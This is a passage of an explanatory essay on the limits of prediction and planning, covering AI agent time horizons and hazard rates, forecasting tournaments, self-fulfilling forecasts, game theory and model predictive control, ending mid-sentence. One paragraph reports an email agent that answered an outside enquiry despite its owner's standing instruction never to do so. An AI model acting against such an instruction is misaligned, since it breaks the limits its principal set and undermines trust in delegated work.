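On average, a planner that uses the corrected values is neither disappointed nor pleasantly surprised, but *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that this guarantee fails when the assumed prior, here given by μ and τ, is wrong. In the table's example with 1,000 plans, a planner that believed the plans varied twice as much as they do would correct the top estimate from 4.6σ to only 3.7σ, although the true value is 2.3σ. The agency can estimate μ and τ from past deliveries,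 but it has to guess them for a kind of plan that nobody has tried.

Companies that run thousands of online experiments face the same problem when they use one experiment both to choose a new feature and to measure its effect. Mudd (2025) and four co-authors propose a correction that adapts to each experiment and so depends less on the choice of prior. A company can also test the winning feature again on new users, since the second measurement played no part in the choice. Retesting works less well for a planner that evaluates plans in a simulator, because running the simulator again removes the luck of a small sample but not errors in the simulator itself, which inflate the same plan's score every time.

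### Chains of steps that must all succeed

Even a plan based on a perfect model can fail if the agent makes a mistake in carrying it out. If each of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and the agent can't repair a failed step, the plan succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Chance that each step succeeds | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
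| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Making failures ten times rarer lets the agent complete plans ten times as long with the same overall chance of success. This is a much larger gain than exhaustive search gets from more compute, or forecasts of a chaotic system get from more precise measurements, since in both cases the horizon grows only logarithmically. Repairing failures has the same effect as preventing them. An agent that fails at 1% of steps but repairs nine failures out of ten completes 100 steps about 90% of the time.

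The chance of completing a long task depends on how failures are distributed, including whether they are independent, as well as on how common they are. Suppose that 99 of the agency's 100 drivers never make a mistake and the other one fails at everything. A randomly chosen driver still succeeds at any given step with probability 0.99, but now also completes all 100 steps with probability 0.99.

### Half-lives of AI agents

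The best data on this question come from tests of AI agents, which are language-model programs that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. METR, a research organisation that runs such tests, summarises the results as a *task time horizon*, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert an hour, however quickly the agent itself works.

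Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the chain of steps explains these curves. A *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. If an agent has the same hazard rate throughout every task, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h),

where h is its 50% horizon. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

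Under this model, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. METR had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI system. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Human success fell more slowly with task length than the model predicts. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but the observed rate was over 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve may combine people of different abilities.

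Other explanations also fit the data. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, like a chess opponent's rating, and claims to explain the data about as well without assuming that a task is a chain of steps.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton compared AI agents to large animals such as whales, which have far more cells that could turn cancerous than mice do but don't get more cancer, probably because they evolved better ways to correct errors.

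Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that the hazard is probably not constant after all. The estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, with little change from older models to newer ones, and were about 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the two curves give very different predictions away from that point:

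| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |

The 99% horizons deserve little trust. With k = 0.37, a person whose 50% horizon is one hour would have a 99% horizon of 0.04 seconds. Ord notes that the curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He leans towards the Weibull because he found it more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability, the level that much useful work requires.

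METR's figures for a much stronger model also depart from the constant-hazard prediction. METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about 3.1 hours, which is at most 0.19 times the 50% horizon. A constant hazard would imply an 80% horizon of at least 5.2 hours. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks of that length, so this is weak evidence about the shape of the curve.

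### Falling hazards or unequal tasks

An agent's overall success curve can look as if its hazard falls over time even when the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose that, at every length, half the tasks are easy for the agent, with a constant hazard of 0.1 an hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 an hour. The agent completes 64% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, it would complete 0.64^5, or about 10%, of five-hour tasks. Instead it completes 31%, and nearly all the tasks it completes are easy ones. Someone who saw only the overall curve would wrongly conclude that the agent became more reliable as it worked.

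Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that it invalidates the inference. METR's fitted curve has the form 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Whenever β is 1 or less, exactly the same curve can come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards or from a mixture of tasks whose hazards all rise, so more data of the same kind cannot settle the question. β is below 1 whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. The figures for Mythos Preview meet this condition, so they are compatible with falling, constant or rising hazards within each task.

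Repeated runs of the same task can show how much difficulty varies among tasks of a given length. If these tasks are all equally difficult, the chance that two runs both succeed is the square of the chance that one does. If the agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others, the two chances are equal. METR's data lie between these extremes. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that all runs had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

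Comparing the curve for one success with the curve for two successes out of two shows whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. Succeeding twice means getting through the task's risks twice, which, with a constant hazard, is as likely as completing one task of double the length. In the example above, the agent succeeds in both of two runs at a one-hour task 48% of the time, and it completes a single two-hour task equally often. If the hazard rises during a task, the equivalent single task is less than twice as long, and if the hazard falls, it is more than twice as long. In the Weibull case, it is 2^(1/k) times as long.

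Zhao applied this test to two sets of METR's records, one with 41,629 runs of 170 tasks and the other with 24,008 runs of 228 tasks. No model showed a clear sign of falling hazards. Comparisons of runs launched at different times pointed to rising hazards for all five of the strongest models in the older set, but for only three of the five in the newer set. When Zhao left out tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

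The result depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm. The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and runs of one task must not share accidental causes of failure, such as a server fault, because these would make hazards appear to rise. Even if both assumptions hold, a rising hazard may mean only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. It shows that mistakes compound within a run only if a four-hour task is like a two-hour task that goes on for longer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* is also a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao reports checking the proofs. The assumptions about the data are a bigger concern than the mathematics, since the central identity can be proved in one line. Zhao recommends testing agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths.

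The overall curve is enough to predict how often an agent will complete an unfamiliar ten-hour task, whatever the cause of the curve's shape. The cause matters when deciding whether to let a run continue. If tasks differ only in difficulty, five hours without a mistake is a good sign, because it suggests that the task is easy. If the risk of a mistake rises as each task goes on, that good sign has to be weighed against the higher risk in the remaining hours.

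### Early mistakes and lookahead

To find out how mistakes arise, researchers have to examine the steps of a run as well as its result. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with language models that answer questions by moving through a network of facts. To find the birthplace of a film's director, for instance, an agent follows a link from the film to the director and another from the director to a town. Every link leads where its label indicates, and the network the agent receives always contains a correct path, so uncertainty about the world can't explain the agent's failures.

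They compared four ways of choosing links. In single-step choice, the agent takes whichever link looks best. In beam search, it keeps several partial paths and ranks them by the scores of their links so far. In lookahead, it simulates where each link would lead before choosing. The fourth method, FLARE, combines Monte Carlo tree search with replanning after every move and by default simulates three steps ahead.

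| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Correct answers on the hardest question set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

A trap here is a link that looks best at first but leads to a poor part of the network. When the experimenters forced every method to start with a correct link, the methods did equally well, and when they forced every method into a trap, all of them failed. The first choice therefore accounted for most of the difference between the methods. Beam search fell into more traps than single-step choice, much as the optimizer's curse would suggest, because it considers more options but judges them by the same misleading scores. It still answered more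 questions correctly, perhaps because it also keeps some good paths. Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that, for any number of paths a beam search keeps, there are problems in which it discards the best one after the first step.

Their broader claim, that reasoning is not planning, goes further than the evidence. It follows partly from their definition of reasoning as choosing each step by its immediate score. A model that writes out the consequences of several options before acting is looking ahead, even if this is called reasoning. The detailed diagnosis used LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and the strongest model in the main comparison was GPT-4o. Both are much older than the models that wrote valid plans of hundreds of steps. The study's results also include a counterexample. In a simulated household, an agent with FLARE completed 77.8% of tasks, but an agent trained by trial and error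 to think before acting completed 77.4% without any explicit search. The experiments do support the claims that an agent must judge its first steps by their later consequences, and that it can either learn to do so in training or work out those consequences at the time.

### Sudden derailment and steady decay

If agents rarely recover from their first serious error, a typical run goes well until one wrong step ruins it, rather than getting gradually worse. The curve of average success can still be smooth, just as a lump of radioactive material decays smoothly although each atom decays in an instant. The shape of the curve shows only whether such an error becomes more likely as tasks get longer.

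In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics by inserting extra subtasks or joining several tasks together. They report that in all four areas, the success of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet dropped sharply beyond a certain point, rather than falling in proportion to the number of subtasks. Success on web tasks collapsed after very few additions, while success on database and operating-system tasks held up for longer.

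A constant failure rate would not produce such a drop. If an agent completed each subtask 80% of the time, its success would go from 80% to 64%, 51% and 41%, with the largest fall at the start. A late collapse suggests that each added subtask is riskier than the last. The record of a long run may no longer fit in the model's context window. Later subtasks may also require more actions, so that a constant failure rate per action looks like a rising rate per subtask. The experiment comes closer than METR's data to what Zhao recommends, because the longer tasks are built from the shorter ones. But it compares success on tasks of different lengths and doesn't measure the hazard at each stage of a run. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well break down at other lengths.

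Wang, Bai and colleagues also used a language model to classify the causes of failure, and its labels agreed closely with a human expert's on 40 runs. The model attributed 72.5% of failures to events during the run, such as bad subplans, misread instructions and errors carried over from earlier steps, and the rest to lost memories, neglected instructions and false assumptions. In one case from a real email system, the owner told an agent at the start never to answer requests from outside the organisation. After hundreds of routine messages, the agent answered a polite enquiry from an outsider, although the instruction was still in the text available to it. The steps before such a failure may all be correct and show no sign of it.

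The failure rate also depends on the software around the model, which stores its notes, runs its tools and restarts it after errors. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks when this software is better. The survey lists as open problems how much of an agent's success on long tasks is due to the model itself, and whether any general theory can predict it.

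## Forecasting people, societies and opponents

Human affairs are harder to forecast than the weather in one way, because people who hear a forecast may change what they do. In other ways human affairs are easier to forecast. Most borders, governments and prices will be much the same next month as they are now, so someone who always predicts no change will usually be right. A forecaster shows skill only by beating simple rules like this.

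### From one year ahead to twenty-five

The psychologist Philip Tetlock started collecting experts' forecasts in the 1980s. For the study he published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, 284 experts gave probabilities for events such as changes of leader and turns in the economy, mostly one to five years ahead. The usual measure for such forecasts is the *Brier score*, (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

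In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject the popular summary of the study, repeated by the Long Now Foundation, that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp". Experts did struggle to beat people from other fields, and on leaders, policies and economic indicators they had trouble beating someone who assumed that events would happen as often as before. Their accuracy fell with time, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the question.

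Later tournaments, including one run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, showed that some people forecast far better than others. Tetlock's team called the best forecasters *superforecasters*. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters distinguished what would happen from what would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. In a chaotic system, forecasting five times as far ahead would require an enormous gain in precision, so the regular forecasters were probably making poor use of information available to anyone. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that accuracy was associated with intelligence, political knowledge, an open-minded style of thinking,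 training in probability, work in teams, and more time spent deliberating and updating.

Almost all of this evidence covers less than five years. The 2024 paper also scores two small, longer-range exercises that Tetlock ran in 1988, with 13 forecasters, and in 1997, with 34. The forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 candidate states was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance.

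| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 cases | 9 of 40 cases |
| Brier score for always giving the average frequency of change | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in Brier score per extra year ahead | 0.002 | 0.005 |

When forecasting nuclear weapons, experts made less than half the error of a forecaster who knew only the average frequency. When forecasting borders, they made about three-quarters as much error as that forecaster, and non-experts did slightly better than the experts.

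Skill fades more slowly than the rising scores suggest. Only one of the 42 nuclear cases came out "yes" within five years, so a baseline forecaster who knew that frequency in advance and forecast it for every case would have scored 0.02. Five came out "yes" within 25 years, which raises the baseline score to 0.10. The forecasters' scores rose less, so their lead over the baseline was larger at 25 years than at five. Border forecasts fared worse, scoring about 0.15 at 25 years against a baseline of 0.17.

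The evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues stress. Participants spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Because the paper counts each country once for every period and exercise, Pakistan's tests account for five of the ten "yes" outcomes.

People who dismiss rare disasters also score well over a quiet quarter-century. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average 5% chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. The experts scored better because no weapon was used, but they would have scored worse if one had been. Nobody can rerun the period to see which group judged the risk correctly.

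### Predicting single lives

Researchers can test forecasts about individual people on thousands of cases. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams received data on about 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine and covering nearly 13,000 variables. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's loss of a job. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship and about 5% in the other four outcomes, and a simple regression on four variables did almost as well.

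The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes the result as evidence that much of any person's life is unpredictable. He describes the models as only slightly better than chance. The comparison with the small regression is more informative, because it shows how little the teams gained from the extra data and effort.

There are less sweeping explanations. The surveys may have left out what matters most, such as the influence of a particular teacher or friend. With only four thousand families and 13,000 variables, a complex model is also likely to overfit and do no better than a simple one. And the outcomes themselves are measured with error. If 30% of the variation in a hardship score is measurement error, a forecaster who knew everything about the family could still explain only 70% of the variation.

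Larger samples and better questions would help if any of these explanations is right, but not if the outcomes depend on accidents that happen after age nine. The contest can't show which is true, because every team worked from the same records. The shared ceiling of 160 teams is good evidence of a limit on what can be predicted from those records, but weaker evidence that no one could know more about the families.

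### AI forecasters against the best people

Claims that language models forecast as well as superforecasters go back to 2024, but most were based on questions that had already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) points out that the answers to such questions can leak in through a model's training or its search results. The best current evidence comes from two comparisons that used questions still open when the forecasters answered.

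ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses what Epoch AI describes as "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and conflict records. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events.

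The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of questions they never saw. According to *The copier line* (2026), the human score gives 57 resolved market questions as much weight as 521 dataset questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, has objected repeatedly. It argues in *Not So Fast* that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed set of past human forecasts, and in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that with new AI entries every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that the baseline grows less reliable with time and plans a new human round.

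Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the problem of an old baseline by giving the same questions each season to a team of its professional forecasters ("Pros") and to AI programs ("bots"). It then compares the Pros with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means a tie.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
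| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the last difference, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either side could have a modest lead. Four Pros still beat every individual bot. AI systems came first, second and fifth in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to anyone, though the Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best.

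This happened sooner than some expected. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027, but the projection was for ordinary models with a standard prompt. Specialised systems, which run many searches and combine several forecasts, were already well ahead of those. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew his view of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. (He works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems.)

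All of these questions concern the near future. Metaculus runs its autumn 2026 cup for about four months, from 28 August to 1 January. A system can enter the main ForecastBench ranking 50 days after submitting its forecasts, so its first score is based on questions that resolved within that time.

### How much headroom is left

Machines and the best people are now about equally good at forecasting on short questions. This could mean that both are close to the limit of what can be known, or that machines are passing the human level on their way to something much better. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan hold the first view. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance causes most of the remaining error. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development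 of Artificial Superintelligence?*, argues that limits to prediction are real but do not show that people are near them. The gap between superforecasters and regular forecasters partly supports him, because it shows that most people were far from the limit, but it doesn't show how far the best people are from it. Scores over the next year or two should help show which view is right, since machines will soon be clearly ahead if they keep improving at the recent rate.

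Cheaper forecasts are useful to a planner even if they are no more accurate. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from FutureSearch, an AI company, costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At the lower price, an agency with a hundred candidate plans could afford a forecast for each.

However, a planner needs to know what will happen *if* it adopts a plan. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from Astral Codex Ten, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. An accurate conditional forecast can also mislead. If an agency sends extra lorries in weeks when it expects trouble, deliveries may run late more often in those weeks, even though the lorries don't cause the delays. Testing causal forecasts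 requires rerunning history with one thing changed. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and replay the game from there many times.

Nobody has yet tested AI forecasters over several years, because good ones have not existed for long enough. Old human forecasts are a poor substitute because their wording often makes them hard to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains. Argument doesn't settle long-range questions either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters discuss threats to humanity for four months, with rewards for persuading each other, but neither group changed the other's views much.

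### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a radio station forecasts what share of drivers will take the pass on Saturday. If it broadcast nothing, 80% would. The busier the forecast, the more drivers stay away, so that a forecast of f leads to an actual share of

r(f) = 0.8 − 0.6f.

The station's forecast that 80% will take the pass would be right if the station kept it secret, but if the station announces it, only 32% do.

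Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later helped found game theory, argued in 1928 that such reactions make correct public forecasts of the economy impossible. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can take its own effect into account and still be correct, so that r(f) = f. In the example, the station can announce 50%, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 is exactly 50%. Such a forecast always exists if the outcome is a share between 0 and 100% and a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in behaviour. The true share can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 100%.

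The condition about small changes is essential. If every driver avoids the pass when the forecast is above 50% and takes it otherwise, no announced forecast comes true.

In some situations, more than one forecast would come true if people believed it. If bank depositors expect few others to empty their accounts, few do, but if they expect a run on the bank, nearly all of them join it. A forecaster they trust could predict either outcome and be right, so the forecaster would be choosing the outcome as well as predicting it.

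The proof also doesn't show how to find the right forecast. The station needs to know how drivers react, or to learn it by trial and error. If it announces each week what happened the week before, its forecasts go from 80% to 32%, 61% and 43%, and gradually approach 50%. If drivers reacted twice as strongly, the same procedure would overshoot by more each time. More intelligence would help the station work out how drivers react, so this obstacle is less serious than Morgenstern supposed.

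### Opponents who randomise

Morgenstern's example was Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. Moriarty wants to get off at the same station as Holmes, and Holmes wants to get off at a different one. Neither announces his choice, but each can follow the other's reasoning, so neither can settle on a station that is still a good choice once the other works it out.

Matching pennies is the simplest game of this type. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ. Against an opponent who shows heads with probability p, a matcher who always shows heads earns on average

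p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

At p = 0.5, the matcher's average payoff is zero whether it shows heads, tails or any mixture of the two. If the opponent decides by tossing a fair coin out of sight, the matcher can't improve this average by reasoning about past rounds, psychology or physics. At p = 0.6, a matcher who has noticed the bias earns an average of 0.2 a round. Chance can obscure this small edge for a while, but the matcher has about a 97% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds.

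John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928 extends the result to every game in which two players have a finite number of options and one's gain is the other's loss. If a(i, j) is what the first player wins when the players choose options i and j, and p and q are the probabilities with which they choose them, then

max over p of min over q of Σ p(i) q(j) a(i, j) = min over q of max over p of Σ p(i) q(j) a(i, j) = v.

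Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, v. The first player can guarantee an average payoff of at least v whatever the second does, and the second can hold the first to v. In matching pennies, v is zero. However intelligent the first player is, it can't average more than v against an opponent who uses the strategy that guarantees this limit.

The theorem protects a weak player only if that player can find the right probabilities. In matching pennies, flipping a coin is enough. Perfect play in chess needs no randomness, but nobody can compute it, so in practice the theorem doesn't protect a weak player from a strong one. A highly capable agent therefore has little to gain against an opponent who randomises in simple contests, but potentially a great deal in complicated ones. It may also be able to change the game, for instance by finding out how the coin fell before making its own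 choice.

Even in simple games, people often randomise badly. They tend to switch too often, because long runs don't look random to them. In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built a machine that looked for such patterns and won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds of matching pennies against his colleagues. Practice and high stakes bring people closer to optimal play. Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that top tennis players won about equally often whether they served to the left or the right, as minimax play requires, but still switched sides more often than they would by chance. A good predictor can exploit that, at least until the server notices and varies the pattern.

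### Central planning and dispersed knowledge

A government that plans a whole economy has to forecast the behaviour of millions of people, many of whom will react to the plan or try to get round it. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the main obstacle is that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among all these people. Each knows their own circumstances, such as a machine standing idle or a lorry leaving half empty, and much of this knowledge is out of date by the time anyone could report it. Prices let people adjust to each other's circumstances without reporting them. If a mine closes and tin becomes scarce, the price of tin rises, and users everywhere use less of it even if they don't know why.

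A planner with all that knowledge would still have to compute the plan. The statistician Cosma Shalizi examined this problem in a 2012 essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*. If output grows in proportion to inputs, finding the best plan is a *linear programming* problem, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, but that time grows with roughly the 3.5th power of the number of variables. The Soviet economy had about 12 million kinds of product. If a computer needed one second for a problem with 12,000 variables, it would need about 30 billion seconds (1,000^3.5), or a thousand years, for one with 12 million.

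A computer a million times faster would finish in about nine hours, but a useful plan must also specify where and when each product is needed. Planning for just ten places would multiply the number of variables by ten and the time by about 3,000. A better reply to Shalizi than faster hardware is that most products require only a few others as inputs, and that a planner could accept an approximate plan. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, two advocates of computerised planning, have argued on such grounds that the computation is feasible. Faster machines and better methods don't resolve Shalizi's other objection, that people would first have to agree on what the plan should maximise.

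Some scholars and officials now argue that AI could overcome the informational limits that caused earlier planning to fail. According to The Regulatory Review, Sunstein replies in a recent working paper that AI would lack the data. He builds on a 1964 essay in which Hayek claimed that in a sufficiently complex system nobody can explain why events happened as they did or predict what will happen next. Besides Fragile Families, Sunstein uses the example of whether two strangers will fall in love, which may depend on the morning's weather and on events in their childhoods. He concedes that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might succeed, and that a powerful system with rich data could give accurate ranges of probability. He thinks these ranges might narrow over time, but that for some questions they will never narrow much.

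Sunstein's examples are about individuals, but a planner mostly needs totals. A housing ministry needs to know roughly how many new households will form, not which couples will fall in love, and chance events in individual lives largely cancel out in a total that large. His argument is strongest for fashions, panics and revolutions, where totals are harder to forecast because people influence one another and the chance events add up.

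Data also change once a planner starts to act on them. A factory manager who expects next year's quota to depend on this year's output has a reason to understate what the factory can do. An AI could detect some of this understatement, but managers could also use AI to hide it.

Prediction markets provide a small test of whether a machine can forecast better than market prices. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's holdings on the prediction market Kalshi had gained 6% since June on an initial $100,000, and that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The prices they bet against must have left out some publicly available information. These winners are not a random sample, however, and Preseen's developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat the feat because his AI had already made the easy profits and rivals were competing for the rest.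 The systems also did not replace the market, since they made their money by betting against its prices.

Planning should be compared with how markets actually perform. Buyers and sellers forecast many things badly. For example, they did not foresee the shortages of 2020. But once a shortage begins, prices rise, and buyers and sellers adjust within days to something none of them predicted.

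## How feedback and replanning reduce the need to predict

Buyers and sellers use *feedback* when they adjust to a shortage that none of them predicted. They act, see what happens and act again. An agent that does this often enough can keep a system under control long after its original forecast has become useless.

### Looking once and looking at every step

Suppose a machine has to keep a pole upright. Any lean doubles at each step, and the machine can measure the lean to within 0.01 degrees. An open-loop machine measures once and then makes ten corrections planned in advance. By the end, the initial error of 0.01 degrees has grown to 0.01 × 2^10, or about 10 degrees. A closed-loop machine measures at every step and pushes the pole back by the amount it measured. Each push leaves a lean of at most 0.01 degrees, which doubles to at most 0.02 before the next measurement, so the lean never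 exceeds 0.02 degrees however long the machine runs.

| Steps between measurements | Largest lean, in degrees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 10.24 |

To keep the lean within 0.02 degrees for ten steps without measuring again, the machine would need an initial measurement 512 times as accurate. For twenty steps, it would need one about 524,000 times as accurate. Frequent measurements can also make up for crude ones. A sensor accurate only to 0.16 degrees keeps the lean within 0.32 degrees if it is read at every step, and the better sensor does the same if it is read at every fifth step.

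The closed-loop machine still has to predict how far a push will move the pole, but only roughly and only one step ahead. Even if its pushes are up to 10% too strong or too weak, the lean stays below 0.03, because the machine measures the resulting error before it pushes again.

### Model predictive control

Balancing a pole takes no planning beyond the next push, but a driver has to brake before reaching a bend. For problems that require looking further ahead, engineers use *model predictive control*. The controller measures the current state, uses a model to find the best sequence of, for example, ten actions, and carries out only the first. Then it measures again and makes a new plan. The nine unused actions still affect the choice of the first, because the controller evaluates the sequence as a whole. Sparse sampling and FLARE, described earlier, also replan after each action.

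For some systems, a short planning horizon loses very little. *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (2020) studies linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, with costs that grow with the square of the error. If the controller can foresee disturbances exactly for k steps, its total extra cost over a run of T steps, compared with the best possible policy, is at most on the order of

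λ^(2k) × T + 1,

where λ is a number below 1 that depends on the system. Suppose λ² is one half, so that each further step of foresight halves the first term. Keeping that term at about 1 then takes a horizon of 10 steps for a run of a thousand steps, and 20 for a run of a million. *Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems* (2021) finds the same logarithmic pattern for systems that change over time, if the disturbances are bounded. This matters because looking further ahead can be so expensive. An exhaustive search gains only a few steps from a million times more computation, but here a few more steps are enough for a far longer run.

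Distant events hardly affect the best action now, because the controller will have many chances to respond before they happen. This reasoning applies only if the controller can correct the system. *Near-Optimal Performance of Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2022) proves a similar result for random disturbances under two main conditions. The controls must influence every part of the system that would not settle on its own, and the measurements must reveal every such part.

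When a system is nonlinear or has hard limits, the guarantee is weaker. *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis* (2022) requires a long enough planning horizon and small enough prediction errors to keep the controller close to the best path throughout. If a dispatcher plans only one delivery ahead and the lorry runs out of fuel, it has left that path, and replanning alone cannot bring it back.

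Forecast errors can also shorten the best horizon, as model errors did for the agents that Jiang and colleagues studied. *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (2021) shows that a forecast error for a distant step does exponentially less harm than the same error for the next step, but its bound still favours a short horizon when the errors are large. *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports simulated runs of 100 steps. When all of the controller's data had large errors, a horizon of 20 steps did best and horizons of 30 to 100 did worse. But the shortest horizon tested, 10 steps, did worst when only the disturbance forecasts were wrong.

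### The data-rate theorem

Control theorists have worked out exactly how much information a controller needs to keep an unstable linear system in check. Suppose the controller knows only that the pole's lean is somewhere within a range of width L. If errors grow by a factor a at each step, the range is aL wide one step later. A message of R bits can distinguish 2^R cases, so it can tell the controller which of 2^R equal slices of the range contains the lean. The controller's uncertainty is then

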